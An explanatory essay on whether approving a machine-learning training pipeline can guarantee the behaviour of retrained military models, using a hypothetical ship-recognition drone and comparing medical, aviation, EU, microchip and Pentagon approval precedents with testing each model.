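# Can certifying a training process guarantee the behavior of retrained military models?

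## Retraining, randomness and what a guarantee covers

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behavior mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models to find mines in sonar images and to sort objects in aerial photographs, and they replace the models often because sensors, scenery and the adversary's equipment keep changing. Each replacement needs approval. Testers can examine every new model before it enters service, but this takes time. Under process certification, an authority could instead examine and approve the process that produces the models once, then accept later models on that basis. Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which a separately verified monitor overrides any model output that would break a stated limit.

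Two models trained by the same process on the same data can score equally on the usual test and still behave differently when conditions change. What an authority can guarantee by approving the process depends on what causes these differences and on exactly how the guarantee is worded.

### How a pipeline produces a model

A hypothetical patrol drone photographs the sea and uses a model to recognize ships. The example is invented, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the US Navy, after trying automatic recognition on underwater drones, wanted to explore using it to identify enemy ships. The model gives each image a label, such as warship, cargo vessel, fishing boat or open water. Every month the operators replace the model with a newly trained one.

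Engineers start by collecting images, and people label each one. The team then chooses a design, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights begin at random values, so the first outputs are useless. The training code feeds in a small batch of images and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are w − ηg, where w is the old weights, g is the slope of the loss on that batch and η is the step size. The code repeats this for thousands of batches, usually passing through the whole collection many times.

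Meanwhile, the team compares settings on validation images, which it doesn't use to adjust the weights. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers usually freeze the settings once validation performance stops improving, train one last time on the training and validation data together, and score the result on reserved test data. This is an in-distribution test, because the reserved images come from the same source as the rest. The training pipeline is the whole repeatable process, from data preparation through design, code and settings to the final checks. Retraining means running the pipeline again to produce a replacement model.

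A good score on the in-distribution test supports only a fairly narrow guarantee. The test estimates a model's expected loss, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write as R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Here ℓ is the loss of a model f on images X with true labels Y, drawn from the training distribution P. Because the expected loss is an average, it can hide failures on less common images. If nine images in ten show open water, a model that always returns "open water" is 90% accurate but never finds a ship. The average also covers only images like those the team already has, so the score does not measure how the model performs on other kinds of images.

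### Why militaries retrain, and what they change when they do

New kinds of images arrive all the time. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that a model must also keep up with changing adversary tactics. His colleague Nick Ksiazek said the Navy had cut the time needed to deploy an updated model from six months to less than a week. According to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), the Navy then awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract of up to $99.7 million to expand this work, which combines sonar with visual imaging. Domino's chief operating officer claimed that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. The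 Navy had not commented on the company's comparison, but it is consistent with the faster updates the officials had described two years earlier.

At that pace, a test campaign of several months would cancel most of the gain. The Department of Defense concedes that with continuous retraining, fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past", and it asks for evaluations that apply beyond the tested version of a model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) instead concludes in a briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), that testing has to become continuous and run inside the same software that trains the models, because they need more frequent retraining.

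"Retraining" can mean three things. Engineers can rerun the pipeline on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes the pipeline's random choices. A navy has little operational reason to do this, but researchers do it constantly because any difference between the resulting models must come from chance. Engineers can also keep the pipeline and add new data, as in the ship model's ordinary monthly update, which might add 4,000 photographs from the latest patrols. Finally, they can change the pipeline, for example by picking a new network design and settings to suit a drone's new infrared camera.

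In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, a 2021 article from the Software Engineering Institute, Brower-Sinning concludes that automatically refitting a model to new data with the same process cannot guarantee a good new model. The article explains that automatic refitting treats the new data just like the old, keeps parameters that suited the first data, and proceeds without finding out why the old model had begun to fail. A data scientist who retrains by hand would first compare the old and new data, audit the model's errors and decide which examples to keep, all of which automatic refitting skips.

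A certificate does not apply equally to rerunning a pipeline, retraining on new data and changing the recipe. If approval of a pipeline covers anything, it covers a rerun on the same data. It covers new data only to the extent that the authority has also judged what data may be used. If the recipe changes, the team is no longer using the pipeline the authority examined. The monthly update brings both new data and new random choices, so if the March model does worse in haze than the February model, the team cannot tell from those two models alone whether the new images or the random choices caused the difference.

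### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the randomness is deliberate. The code draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples into a different order for each run. Many pipelines also flip or crop images at random to add variety to a limited collection. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Using the same random seed can make all of these choices repeat from run to run.

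Rounding is harder to control. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Engineers train most neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which partial results arrive can vary from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists further causes in the software, including routines that choose an algorithm automatically.

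Even such tiny discrepancies lead to trained models that behave differently, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* by varying sources of randomness separately and in combination. For each source or combination, they trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The models were about 90% accurate, and when every source varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.26 percentage points. Yet two such models gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. (Two models that are each wrong on a tenth of the images could disagree on anything from none of them to a fifth.) When only the nondeterministic GPU routines varied, the disagreement was still 10.5%.

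Summers and Dinneen trained a model with all randomness under control, then trained it again after changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one model had an accuracy of 30.85% and the other 41.27%. By the end of training, they had reached 90.0% and 90.12%. Over many runs, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as any of the ordinary sources of randomness. Training amplifies small differences, so any change to the weights produces nearly the full variation, and a team that controls all but one source reduces the variation very little. The model was a small image classifier trained on pictures 32 pixels across, but the same pattern appeared in a small language model, where pairs of runs disagreed on about 17% of predictions whichever source varied.

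A certificate would therefore also have to specify the hardware. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), removing all randomness from the training algorithm made repeated runs on an ordinary processor give identical predictions. On a GPU, the weights diverged within 100 steps despite the same precautions. Developers can force repeatable arithmetic on one type of GPU, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that those controls do not carry over to another type, and that models trained on different types can be about equally accurate yet give very different predictions. So a contractor that upgrades its computers could produce a different ship model from the same code, data and seed.

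Even on familiar images, a retrained model can score about the same as the old model while getting some cases wrong that the old model got right. These errors are called regressions. For a patrol drone, the more serious differences between the two models may be on images that the test never included.

### Shift, stress tests and underspecification

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. It occurs when a team trains the ship model on summer photographs and then flies the drone in winter haze. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives another example, a search-and-rescue drone whose training pictures of coasts come from one collection and whose later pictures come from another. For research on weather, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution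 Shift*, simulated aerial images under six sets of conditions and trained a separate object detector on each, so that other researchers can measure how a detector trained in one kind of weather performs in the rest.

A stress test measures behavior that the in-distribution test does not. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish several designs. Testers can score a model separately on parts of an ordinary test set, such as images of fishing boats or of rough seas. They can score it on images that differ from the training images in a known way, such as photographs from a camera the team has never used. Or they can alter individual images, for example by digitally repainting a grey hull white, and check whether the label changes when it should not. In every case, someone has to decide beforehand which conditions matter and how far to depart from the training data. The Department of Defense warns that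 test data too similar to the training data reveal nothing about unfamiliar conditions the model will meet, while data that differ too much may make the model fail without teaching the evaluators anything useful.

A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that have equally good in-distribution scores but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that almost every warship in the training photographs is moving fast and trails a long white wake, while the cargo vessels move slowly. One run might return a model that relies on hull shape, and another run a model that relies on the wake. Both label the reserved test images equally well, because the warships in those images trail wakes too. When the drone flies over a harbor where warships lie at anchor, the model that relies on wakes misses them.

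This differs from a more familiar failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. If the training data made the wake a strictly better guide than the hull, for instance because most hulls were too blurred to make out, any well-trained model would come to depend on the wake, and every retrained model would fail in the harbor. The distinction matters to an approving authority because testing any one model in the harbor will reveal a failure that all the models share, while an underspecified failure can be absent from the tested model and present in its replacement. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in every application they tried, from photographs to medical records. The more the models vary, the less testers can infer about later models from testing one.

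### Three claims that a certificate might make

To certify anything, an authority needs a requirement that a model either meets or fails. Suppose the requirement is that the ship model correctly labels at least 90% of warships in haze. The authority could then certify any of three claims.

The single-model claim is that the model now loaded on the drone meets the requirement. It covers only that model's fixed weights, not those of the model that will replace it, and testers can investigate the claim directly by running the current model on hazy images.

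The universal claim is that every model the pipeline can return meets the requirement. An authority would need a claim this strong to approve each monthly update with full confidence. Testing a few models cannot establish it, because the pipeline could return far more models than anyone will ever train. A proof about the pipeline might establish it, as might a final check inside the pipeline that stops any model that falls short. However, such a check is itself a test of each model, and it is only as reliable as the hazy images it uses.

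The share claim is that a fresh run of the pipeline has at least a stated probability q of producing a model that meets the requirement. If q is 0.95, at least 95 in 100 models should meet the requirement in the long run. That figure is easy to confuse with the 90 in 100 in the requirement itself, which is the share of warships that one model must label correctly.

Suppose that testers retrain the ship model twenty times with different seeds, and that nineteen of the models meet the requirement while one finds only 70 warships in 100. The universal claim is false, and later successes can't change that. The share claim may well still hold, because it allows for some failures (how many retrainings it takes to support a given value of q is a statistical question). The nineteen single-model claims also hold, because each rests on that model's own test.

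The share claim gains this resilience by guaranteeing less about any particular month. With q at 0.95 and monthly updates, a navy could field a substandard model about one month in twenty, without knowing which month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of missing a warship and on whether something else would catch the error.

A probability also needs a stated population. Twenty training runs with random seeds on January's photographs are a fair sample of how chance affects a model trained on those photographs, but they do not show how February's data will affect it. That data may include a new class of vessel or a coat of paint that an adversary chose because it confuses the drone. An authority that wants its share claim to cover the monthly update therefore has to assume a limit on how far the new data may differ from the old, and check each month that the data stay within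 it.

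## The case for certifying the training process

Suppose a navy replaces the model its drones use to recognize ships every month, and needs two months to test each replacement. It will always have two test campaigns running, and every model will be two months out of date when it enters service. If the navy keeps separate versions for five seas, its testers must test sixty models a year. Hiring more testers lets the navy run more campaigns at once, but the delay remains if each campaign still takes two months. During that delay, the drones use an older model, which may already be failing to recognize ships with new paint or a new class of vessel.

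Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Pentagon's CDAO, argue in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the US military has to field AI faster than it could in the past, and that uncertainty over testing and approval has slowed adoption. Skilled people are also scarce. Brower-Sinning considers retraining by hand effective but costly, slow and dependent on whether data scientists are available.

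Retraining replaces the model's weights, but the labeling instructions, the training code and the rules for choosing data can stay the same for years. If an inspector finds that two labelers disagree about what counts as a warship, correcting the instructions once improves every later model. Inspecting the process also exposes faults that a tester who receives only the finished model and its score cannot detect. For example, the score will be too high if near-identical photographs from one patrol end up in both the training set and the reserved test set.

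### Strong and weak certification

Process certification can be strong or weak. Under strong certification, later models enter service on the basis of the pipeline's approval alone. Under weak certification, each new model must also pass an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks with pass marks that the authority approved along with the pipeline. The two forms differ in whether anyone can still reject a model from an approved pipeline because of its own results.

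The strong form needs either the universal claim or a share claim with a probability high enough for the authority to accept. In the weak form, approval of the pipeline only has to cover what the acceptance test does not measure. If the test measures how many warships a model finds in haze, for example, nobody has to infer that figure from the process. The weak form saves less time, but engineers can automate a fixed test and run it overnight, which they can't do with a campaign of trial flights.

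Regulators and armed forces already approve processes in several other fields. Supporters can cite these as precedents, though most are examples of the weak form.

### Medical devices

The closest precedent is in medicine, where manufacturers also retrain models already in use. A manufacturer must normally submit a device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes the agency has already approved as part of a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current, nonbinding advice on writing these plans.

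In the December 2024 edition, FDA divided a plan into three parts. The first describes each intended change, and FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the August 2025 edition in similar terms, saying that the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new filing but needs one if a change is missing from the plan or cannot meet its acceptance criteria.

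The protocol contains most of what a military authority would want to copy. For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect and label new data, what will trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, how it will test the result and how it will release the update. FDA wants the test data kept away from the developers and generally collected at different sites from the training data. It also asks how the manufacturer will stop developers from gradually learning the contents of a test set they reuse, and whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

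The manufacturer then runs each retrained model through the protocol's tests. If the model misses the acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the old model in place. One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new model must produce significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

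FDA expects manufacturers to compare a new version with both the original device and the previous version, because small declines can add up. If the ship model's acceptance test allowed the share of warships it finds to drop by one percentage point with each version, the model could be 12 points worse after a year of monthly updates without ever having failed the test.

This is weak certification, because much of the assurance comes from the test. FDA's long list of questions for manufacturers includes none about how much the models from repeated training runs differ. A regulator that relied on the process alone would need to know this, but here a bad model should fail its own test, provided that the test measures the right thing. The plan removes the wait for a new agency review, but the manufacturer still has to test each retrained model. A navy that copied the scheme would therefore save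 a lot of time if most of its delay came from paperwork and approval meetings, but much less if it came from collecting new test images at sea.

The plan also limits what kind of retraining it covers. FDA's standard example is retraining on new data from the same patient population, with the same type and range of input signal. The device must keep its intended use, and changes outside the plan will probably need a new submission. A share claim needs a corresponding assumption about how far new data may differ from old. These limits are easier to satisfy in a hospital than in a war, where the adversary has a reason to break them.

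### The EU's rule on changes fixed in advance

The European Union's AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea, though it is a precedent only by analogy because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, any substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But when a system keeps learning after it enters service, paragraph 4 does not count changes to the system and its performance as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The page does not yet include the EU Digital Omnibus's amendments to Article 43.

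The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered the changes, and describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a system that updates itself in the field better than a model that a team retrains at headquarters each month and then chooses whether to release, so it is debatable whether the exception applies to the retrained model.

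Paragraph 4 looks closer to strong certification than the American plan does, because it requires no test of each new version. However, the provider must fix both the change and the performance in advance. The exception doesn't cover a retrained model that performs worse than the documentation allows, and the provider can discover this only by measuring, so in practice it still needs some form of testing. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. A military authority that wanted an independent judgment of the pipeline would have to follow a different example.

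### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation offers the best reason for inspecting a process. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. No test campaign can demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers also have to show that they controlled each step of development, from the requirements to the final checks. This practice is called development assurance.

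The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting this practice to machine learning under the name learning assurance. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, it sets objectives for each step in developing the trained model and the system around it. Engineers develop ordinary aviation software in a V-shaped sequence, working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA draws learning assurance as a W that overlaps this V and the separate safety assessment. Its concept paper for machine-learning applications also scales the objectives according to risk.

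Two of the concept paper's objectives concern stability. The first is to analyze whether the learning algorithm still produces much the same model when the training data change slightly. The second is for the applicant to verify that the trained model gives similar outputs when its input changes slightly. An authority that wants to accept future models needs to know the result of the first analysis. The paper also calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible.

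Whether a training process appears stable depends heavily on what the applicant measures. An applicant who reported only accuracy would call the process in Summers and Dinneen's experiments stable, even though individual predictions changed from one training run to the next.

Under learning assurance, the developer compiles evidence about the training process alongside tests of a particular model, and both support the approval of that model. This does not allow the developer to install later models unexamined. Learning assurance is also unfinished as a source of rules, since EASA presented the concept paper as anticipated guidance, which a rulemaking task would develop into a general framework. The precedent supports requiring evidence about the process in addition to a test score, but not dropping the test.

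### Microchip production lines

The US military has approved production processes for microchips on a large scale. To join the Qualified Manufacturers List under specification MIL-PRF-38535, a chip maker must have its production line certified. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) database showed 15,180 parts under the specification on 1 April 2026. According to the specification text reproduced by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the manufacturer must establish a baseline for its process flow and, once listed, continually meet or improve on it.

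The manufacturer can change the process without asking for a new certificate each time. According to a summary on an electronics reference site, *Mil-PRF-38535 Standard*, the company sets up a technical review board that controls process changes and the qualification of every process. The company may then make improvements on its own, usually by removing steps that add no value, as long as data show that the products still meet military standards. This is attractive to anyone who wants a certified pipeline to evolve, because the company needs less outside permission when it has a standing board and data to justify each change.

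This too is weak certification, because the chips are still tested. Under the preamble to the list, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, companies may supply as qualified only products they manufactured, assembled and tested on the certified lines, and the products must meet every provision of the specification.

Chip manufacturing differs from model training in two ways. A chip line makes the same design repeatedly, so engineers can measure how far each part strays from a known target. The ship pipeline receives different photographs every month and is supposed to produce a different model, so the navy may not want one that is close to last month's. Testing the product itself is also much less expensive for models. Each chip has its own flaws, so a buyer of ten thousand chips would have to test all ten thousand, and that expense makes it sensible to rely on the chip line instead. Copies of a trained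 model are identical files, so one test campaign covers every drone that carries the file, provided the drones have the same cameras and computers.

### Continuous authorization of military software

Before a US military system can run on a network, an official must accept the cybersecurity risk and sign an authorization to operate. Repeating this for every new version would make frequent releases impossible. In a February 2022 memorandum, the Department of Defense described a continuous authorization for teams that constantly monitor their security controls, can actively defend the system against attack, and build the software in an approved development environment with a secure supply chain. These teams can release new versions without getting a new signature each time.

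Here the official does approve a way of working, but an approved development environment still scans and tests each version automatically, and a version that fails should not be released. The authorization also covers only cybersecurity, so an update to the ship model could contain no malicious code, come from a trusted supplier and pass every scan, yet miss half the warships in haze.

The Pentagon's newer policy adds a performance check for AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes the department's components responsible for verifying, before deployment, that each AI-enabled capability performs well enough against its benchmarks, and for monitoring those benchmarks in operation (separate military rules cover retesting). Kapusta and colleagues likewise hold that a declaration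 of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, including revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

### What learning theory can guarantee

Supporters of the strong form have one argument that does not depend on precedent. Learning theory provides mathematical guarantees about training procedures, and some hold for every model a procedure could return.

Let F be the set of models that the ship pipeline can produce, and let |F| be their number, which must be finite and fixed before anyone looks at the data. The pipeline trains on n images, drawn independently from the distribution P. For a model f, let R̂(f) be the fraction of those n images that it labels wrongly, and R_P(f) the fraction it would get wrong over the whole distribution. Choose a small probability δ, such as 0.05. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in F satisfies

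R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate of a single model chosen in advance exceeds the measured one by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of |F| models is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, |F|e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

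The bound covers all the models at once, so it doesn't matter which of them a particular random seed produces. In that respect it is the kind of universal claim that strong certification requires. The probability δ refers to the draw of the training images. If δ is 0.05, then for up to one in twenty such draws, the inequality may fail for some model.

The first problem is the size of F. For a small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, F contains 2 to the power of 32 million possible models, so ln|F| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. The navy would need about 4.4 billion labeled images to bring the square root down to 0.05. Theorists have found tighter bounds that do not simply count the possible models, but the standard ones still assume that the images the model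 is used on come from the same distribution as the training images.

The formula gives a useful guarantee when F is small. Suppose the team has trained twenty candidate models and then scores them on 10,000 images that were not used in training. With |F| = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.017. With 95% probability, none of the twenty has a true error rate more than 1.7 percentage points above its measured one. But the team obtained this guarantee by testing each model, so it supports weak certification.

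Both versions apply only to data drawn from the distribution P. If a tenth of next month's images are of a kind that P never produces, and the rest still come from P, the error rate could rise by up to ten percentage points. If all of them are new, the bound allows any error rate. It therefore does not rule out the differences that an underspecified pipeline can produce in new conditions. Kapusta and colleagues similarly note, from an engineering perspective, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behavior of modern models.

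### A defense retraining pipeline

*Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn et al., 2023) describes a pipeline that the drone manufacturer General Atomics uses to retrain a model that recognizes targets at sea. An aircraft's sensors feed the model, which draws boxes around objects and classifies them for an operator. The system records its detections and mistakes and sends them back to the developers. Automated software sorts the incoming data, people label the images, and the developers train many versions of the model in parallel with different settings and selections of data. They then store the chosen model in a registry with its settings and test results.

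Chen and colleagues report that automation cut the time needed to run the pipeline by 75% and raised accuracy by about 10%. Both figures need some care. The time saving is an estimate, based on a standard method for predicting how long an experienced user takes to type, click and carry out simple mental steps. The estimate was 222.3 seconds for the old procedure and 54.0 for the new one. Neither total includes time spent training the model, labeling images, designing experiments or judging results. The saving grows when developers run several experiments, because the old procedure repeats most of its steps for each one. By the paper's formula, five experiments would take about 662 seconds by hand, while the automated pipeline needs only a few more lines in an input file. The saving is still only minutes, and it doesn't measure what an authority would save by testing less.

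Accuracy rose by roughly 10.6% between October 2022 and May 2023, while the training data grew by about 11%. The developers say, plausibly, that the pipeline let them keep up with the incoming data. But they did not run the old procedure on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from automation and how much from having more images.

For a certifying authority, the checks on each new model matter more. The pipeline runs a test after training and saves more than forty measurements and settings, compared with fifteen under the old procedure. A developer reviews the test results and uses their own judgment to pick the model to release. Chen and colleagues mention no pass mark and no check for regressions. After release, monitoring software looks for errors and for signs that the model is performing differently than it did in development.

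The pipeline records the data and settings behind every model, so an inspector can examine them and trace an error in the field back to its origins. However, the developers routinely vary the settings and keep whichever combination works best, so the training process can change from one release to the next. An authority would have to approve the whole search, including the range of settings that developers may try and the rule for choosing among the results, which is largely unwritten at present.

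### Training runs that the buyer cannot see

OpenAI took up the idea of process-level evidence in September 2026, when it proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. A safety case for a training run shifts part of that argument from the finished model to how the company trains it. This falls well short of certifying the process, because a case for one run applies to the next only if the company can show that the same reasoning and evidence still hold.

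A company can write such a case because it controls the training run, but the navy may not have that control. Suppose it buys a general image model from a commercial supplier and trains it further on patrol photographs. It can inspect its own photographs, labels and code, but the supplier may refuse to disclose the original training data or may replace the underlying model without explaining what changed. The objection is that the authority would then certify only the last stage of a longer process.

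The precedents avoid this problem because the applicant makes the product. The FDA deals with the manufacturer, which writes the plan and keeps the records. The Pentagon can inspect a chip line because a company that wants its parts on the list must accept its conditions. A navy could likewise make access a condition of purchase, or have an independent examiner review the supplier's pipeline in confidence. Either arrangement works only if the supplier wants the contract enough to agree, and a company with millions of civilian customers may not.

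If the supplier refuses, the navy can still freeze the version it bought and treat it as a fixed input. It could then certify its own stage of training, and any change to the supplier's model would count as a change to the process and require a new approval. Records help the navy track such changes. According to Harper, the Pentagon's instruction requires software teams that use AI to log the models, versions and significant datasets with which they generate or test software. The navy can learn from a version number that the supplier has changed something, but not how the supplier trained the model or how differently the next one might behave. Strong certification of the full pipeline is impossible without the supplier's cooperation. Under the weak form, the navy would have to rely almost entirely on the acceptance test for the part of the process it cannot see.

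## The case for testing every trained model

A navy can't inspect how a secretive supplier trained a model, but it can run the model on pictures of ships and count the mistakes, just as it can with a model it trained itself. When the patrol drone takes off in March, the particular file of weights it carries determines what it reports. The February model's test results, the inspector's findings on the labeling and the pipeline's record over the past year are indirect evidence about that file, because they apply to the March model only if it resembles the earlier ones. Under model-level testing, testers examine each trained model before it enters service, so they don't have to assume that resemblance.

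### How far an old result carries over

Suppose the February model correctly labeled 94% of warships in haze, against a requirement of 90%, and nobody has yet run the March model on those images. The two scores can differ only because of images to which the models give different labels. If a(f) is the share of images that a model f labels correctly, and d is the share on which models f and g disagree, then

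|a(f) − a(g)| ≤ d.

Summers and Dinneen's retrained classifiers disagreed on an average of 10.7% of images. If the two ship models disagreed on the same share of warships in haze, the March model could score anywhere from 83.3% to 100%, so the February result would not show whether the March model met the requirement. The gap between the two models' scores would probably be smaller than 10.7 points, because the classifiers in that experiment were almost equally accurate, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. But they were tested on familiar images, and if a pipeline is underspecified, there is no reason to expect its models to be equally accurate in haze.

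Evidence about the process could narrow the range. If the navy had trained fifty models and no two had disagreed on more than 2% of hazy warships, the February score would be much more informative. But someone still has to run the March model on hazy images to learn the figure for that model. Testers with labels for those images can then score it directly.

Testing can also catch faults that no inspector thought to look for. A contractor might swap two label codes while merging the new photographs, or a supplier might replace the model the navy builds on without telling the navy. An inspector has to anticipate each of these errors and find a way to check for it, whereas a tester who sees the model miss warships can reject it without knowing the cause.

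The deployed model may differ from the one that training produced. Engineers often shrink a model to fit a small onboard computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, and the rounding can change the label the model gives a borderline image. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different platforms. An approval that covered only the training would not cover these later changes.

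The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Suppose the drone alerts its operator only when the model gives "warship" a score of at least 0.80. For the same anchored ship, the February model returns 0.83 and the March model 0.77. Both rank "warship" first, so both get the image right on an accuracy test, but only the February model triggers an alert.

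No test covers every condition, so even a long test campaign can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter their outputs. Testers still have to infer how the March model will behave at sea from how it behaved in the test. An authority that relies on the process must also first infer that the March model behaves like the models it studied, and the case for testing each model is that it avoids this extra inference.

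### Why aviation checks a compiler's output

Developers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, and its companion on software tools, DO-330. Under these standards, engineers can use an unqualified tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step only if they verify its output.

The usual example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can execute. A faulty compiler could introduce an error that is not in the source code, but aircraft manufacturers seldom qualify their compilers. Instead, they test the compiled program against its requirements. For the most critical software, they also examine compiled instructions that they cannot trace directly to the source code. Under strong certification, a navy would trust its training pipeline more than these manufacturers trust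 compilers that programmers have used for decades.

A supporter of process certification could answer that the navy should qualify its pipeline. DO-330 allows engineers to rely on a qualified tool. It has five levels of qualification, and the strictest applies to a tool that could insert an error into software whose failure would be catastrophic. At that level, the tool's developer must work about as rigorously as the developers of the aircraft software. Some companies have managed to qualify code generators, which turn engineering diagrams into source code.

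A training pipeline is harder to qualify than a compiler, mainly because it has no comparable specification. A programming language's definition determines what any valid program should do, so engineers can write test programs with known right answers. If a compiled test program gives a different answer, the compiler is wrong. Nobody can write down which weights a pipeline should return from 50,000 photographs. The requirement to find 90% of warships in haze applies to the finished model, and testers check it by testing that model.

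A training pipeline also differs from a compiler in its inputs. Reviewers can read a program's source code and compare it with the requirements before engineers compile it. The pipeline's nearest equivalent to source code is its collection of labeled photographs. Reviewers can check that the labels are right, but they can't tell from the photographs whether the trained model will recognize a warship by its hull or by its wake.

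DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation standard, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools, which return the same output for the same input in the same environment. Training on graphics processors often doesn't meet this condition. Even a perfectly repeatable pipeline would be of limited help, because the March model is trained on new photographs. A compiler also receives new input each time, but the language definition determines the correct result, and the navy has no equivalent for determining the correct March weights.

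The Pentagon has recently applied the same logic to code that AI systems write. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. Developers must give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result, however good the tool is. Testing is even more important for a trained model, because developers can at least read code, while a reviewer learns very little from reading several million weights.

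### What US rules require of a changed model

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the ship model does. In the manual, the Department of Defense acknowledges that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models, and says test planners "will consider" this randomness. But that provision appears under a list of things that testing "may include", among them an evaluation of the learning process. A program can therefore choose not to study how much its models vary from one training run to the next.

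The manual sets firmer requirements for planning. Operational testing must keep pace with model development and continue after the system enters service. Test plans must explain when, how and how often developers train the models, and identify the testing, regression checks and validation that go with that training. Program managers must set the criteria that trigger further operational testing after fielding, and plan to monitor the system for changes in its design or surroundings that "may require" additional tests.

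For the monthly ship update, the program must therefore decide in advance what checks a new model will receive. The manual does not specify how extensive they have to be. A program could reserve full operational tests for new sensors or missions and give an ordinary monthly update a short automated check, which would resemble weak certification. Strong certification is much harder to reconcile with the manual, because a plan with no tests for retrained models would hardly keep pace with their development.

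The rules on data also favor testing by someone other than the developer. Developers and testers share one set of test images so that they measure the same thing. The manual requires a second, independent set, which testers withhold from developers and which contains no images from the training, validation or shared test data. This second set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and the manual provides for it to grow over time. Program managers must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers thus examine the process as well as the model, and use what they learn to decide where the model might fail.

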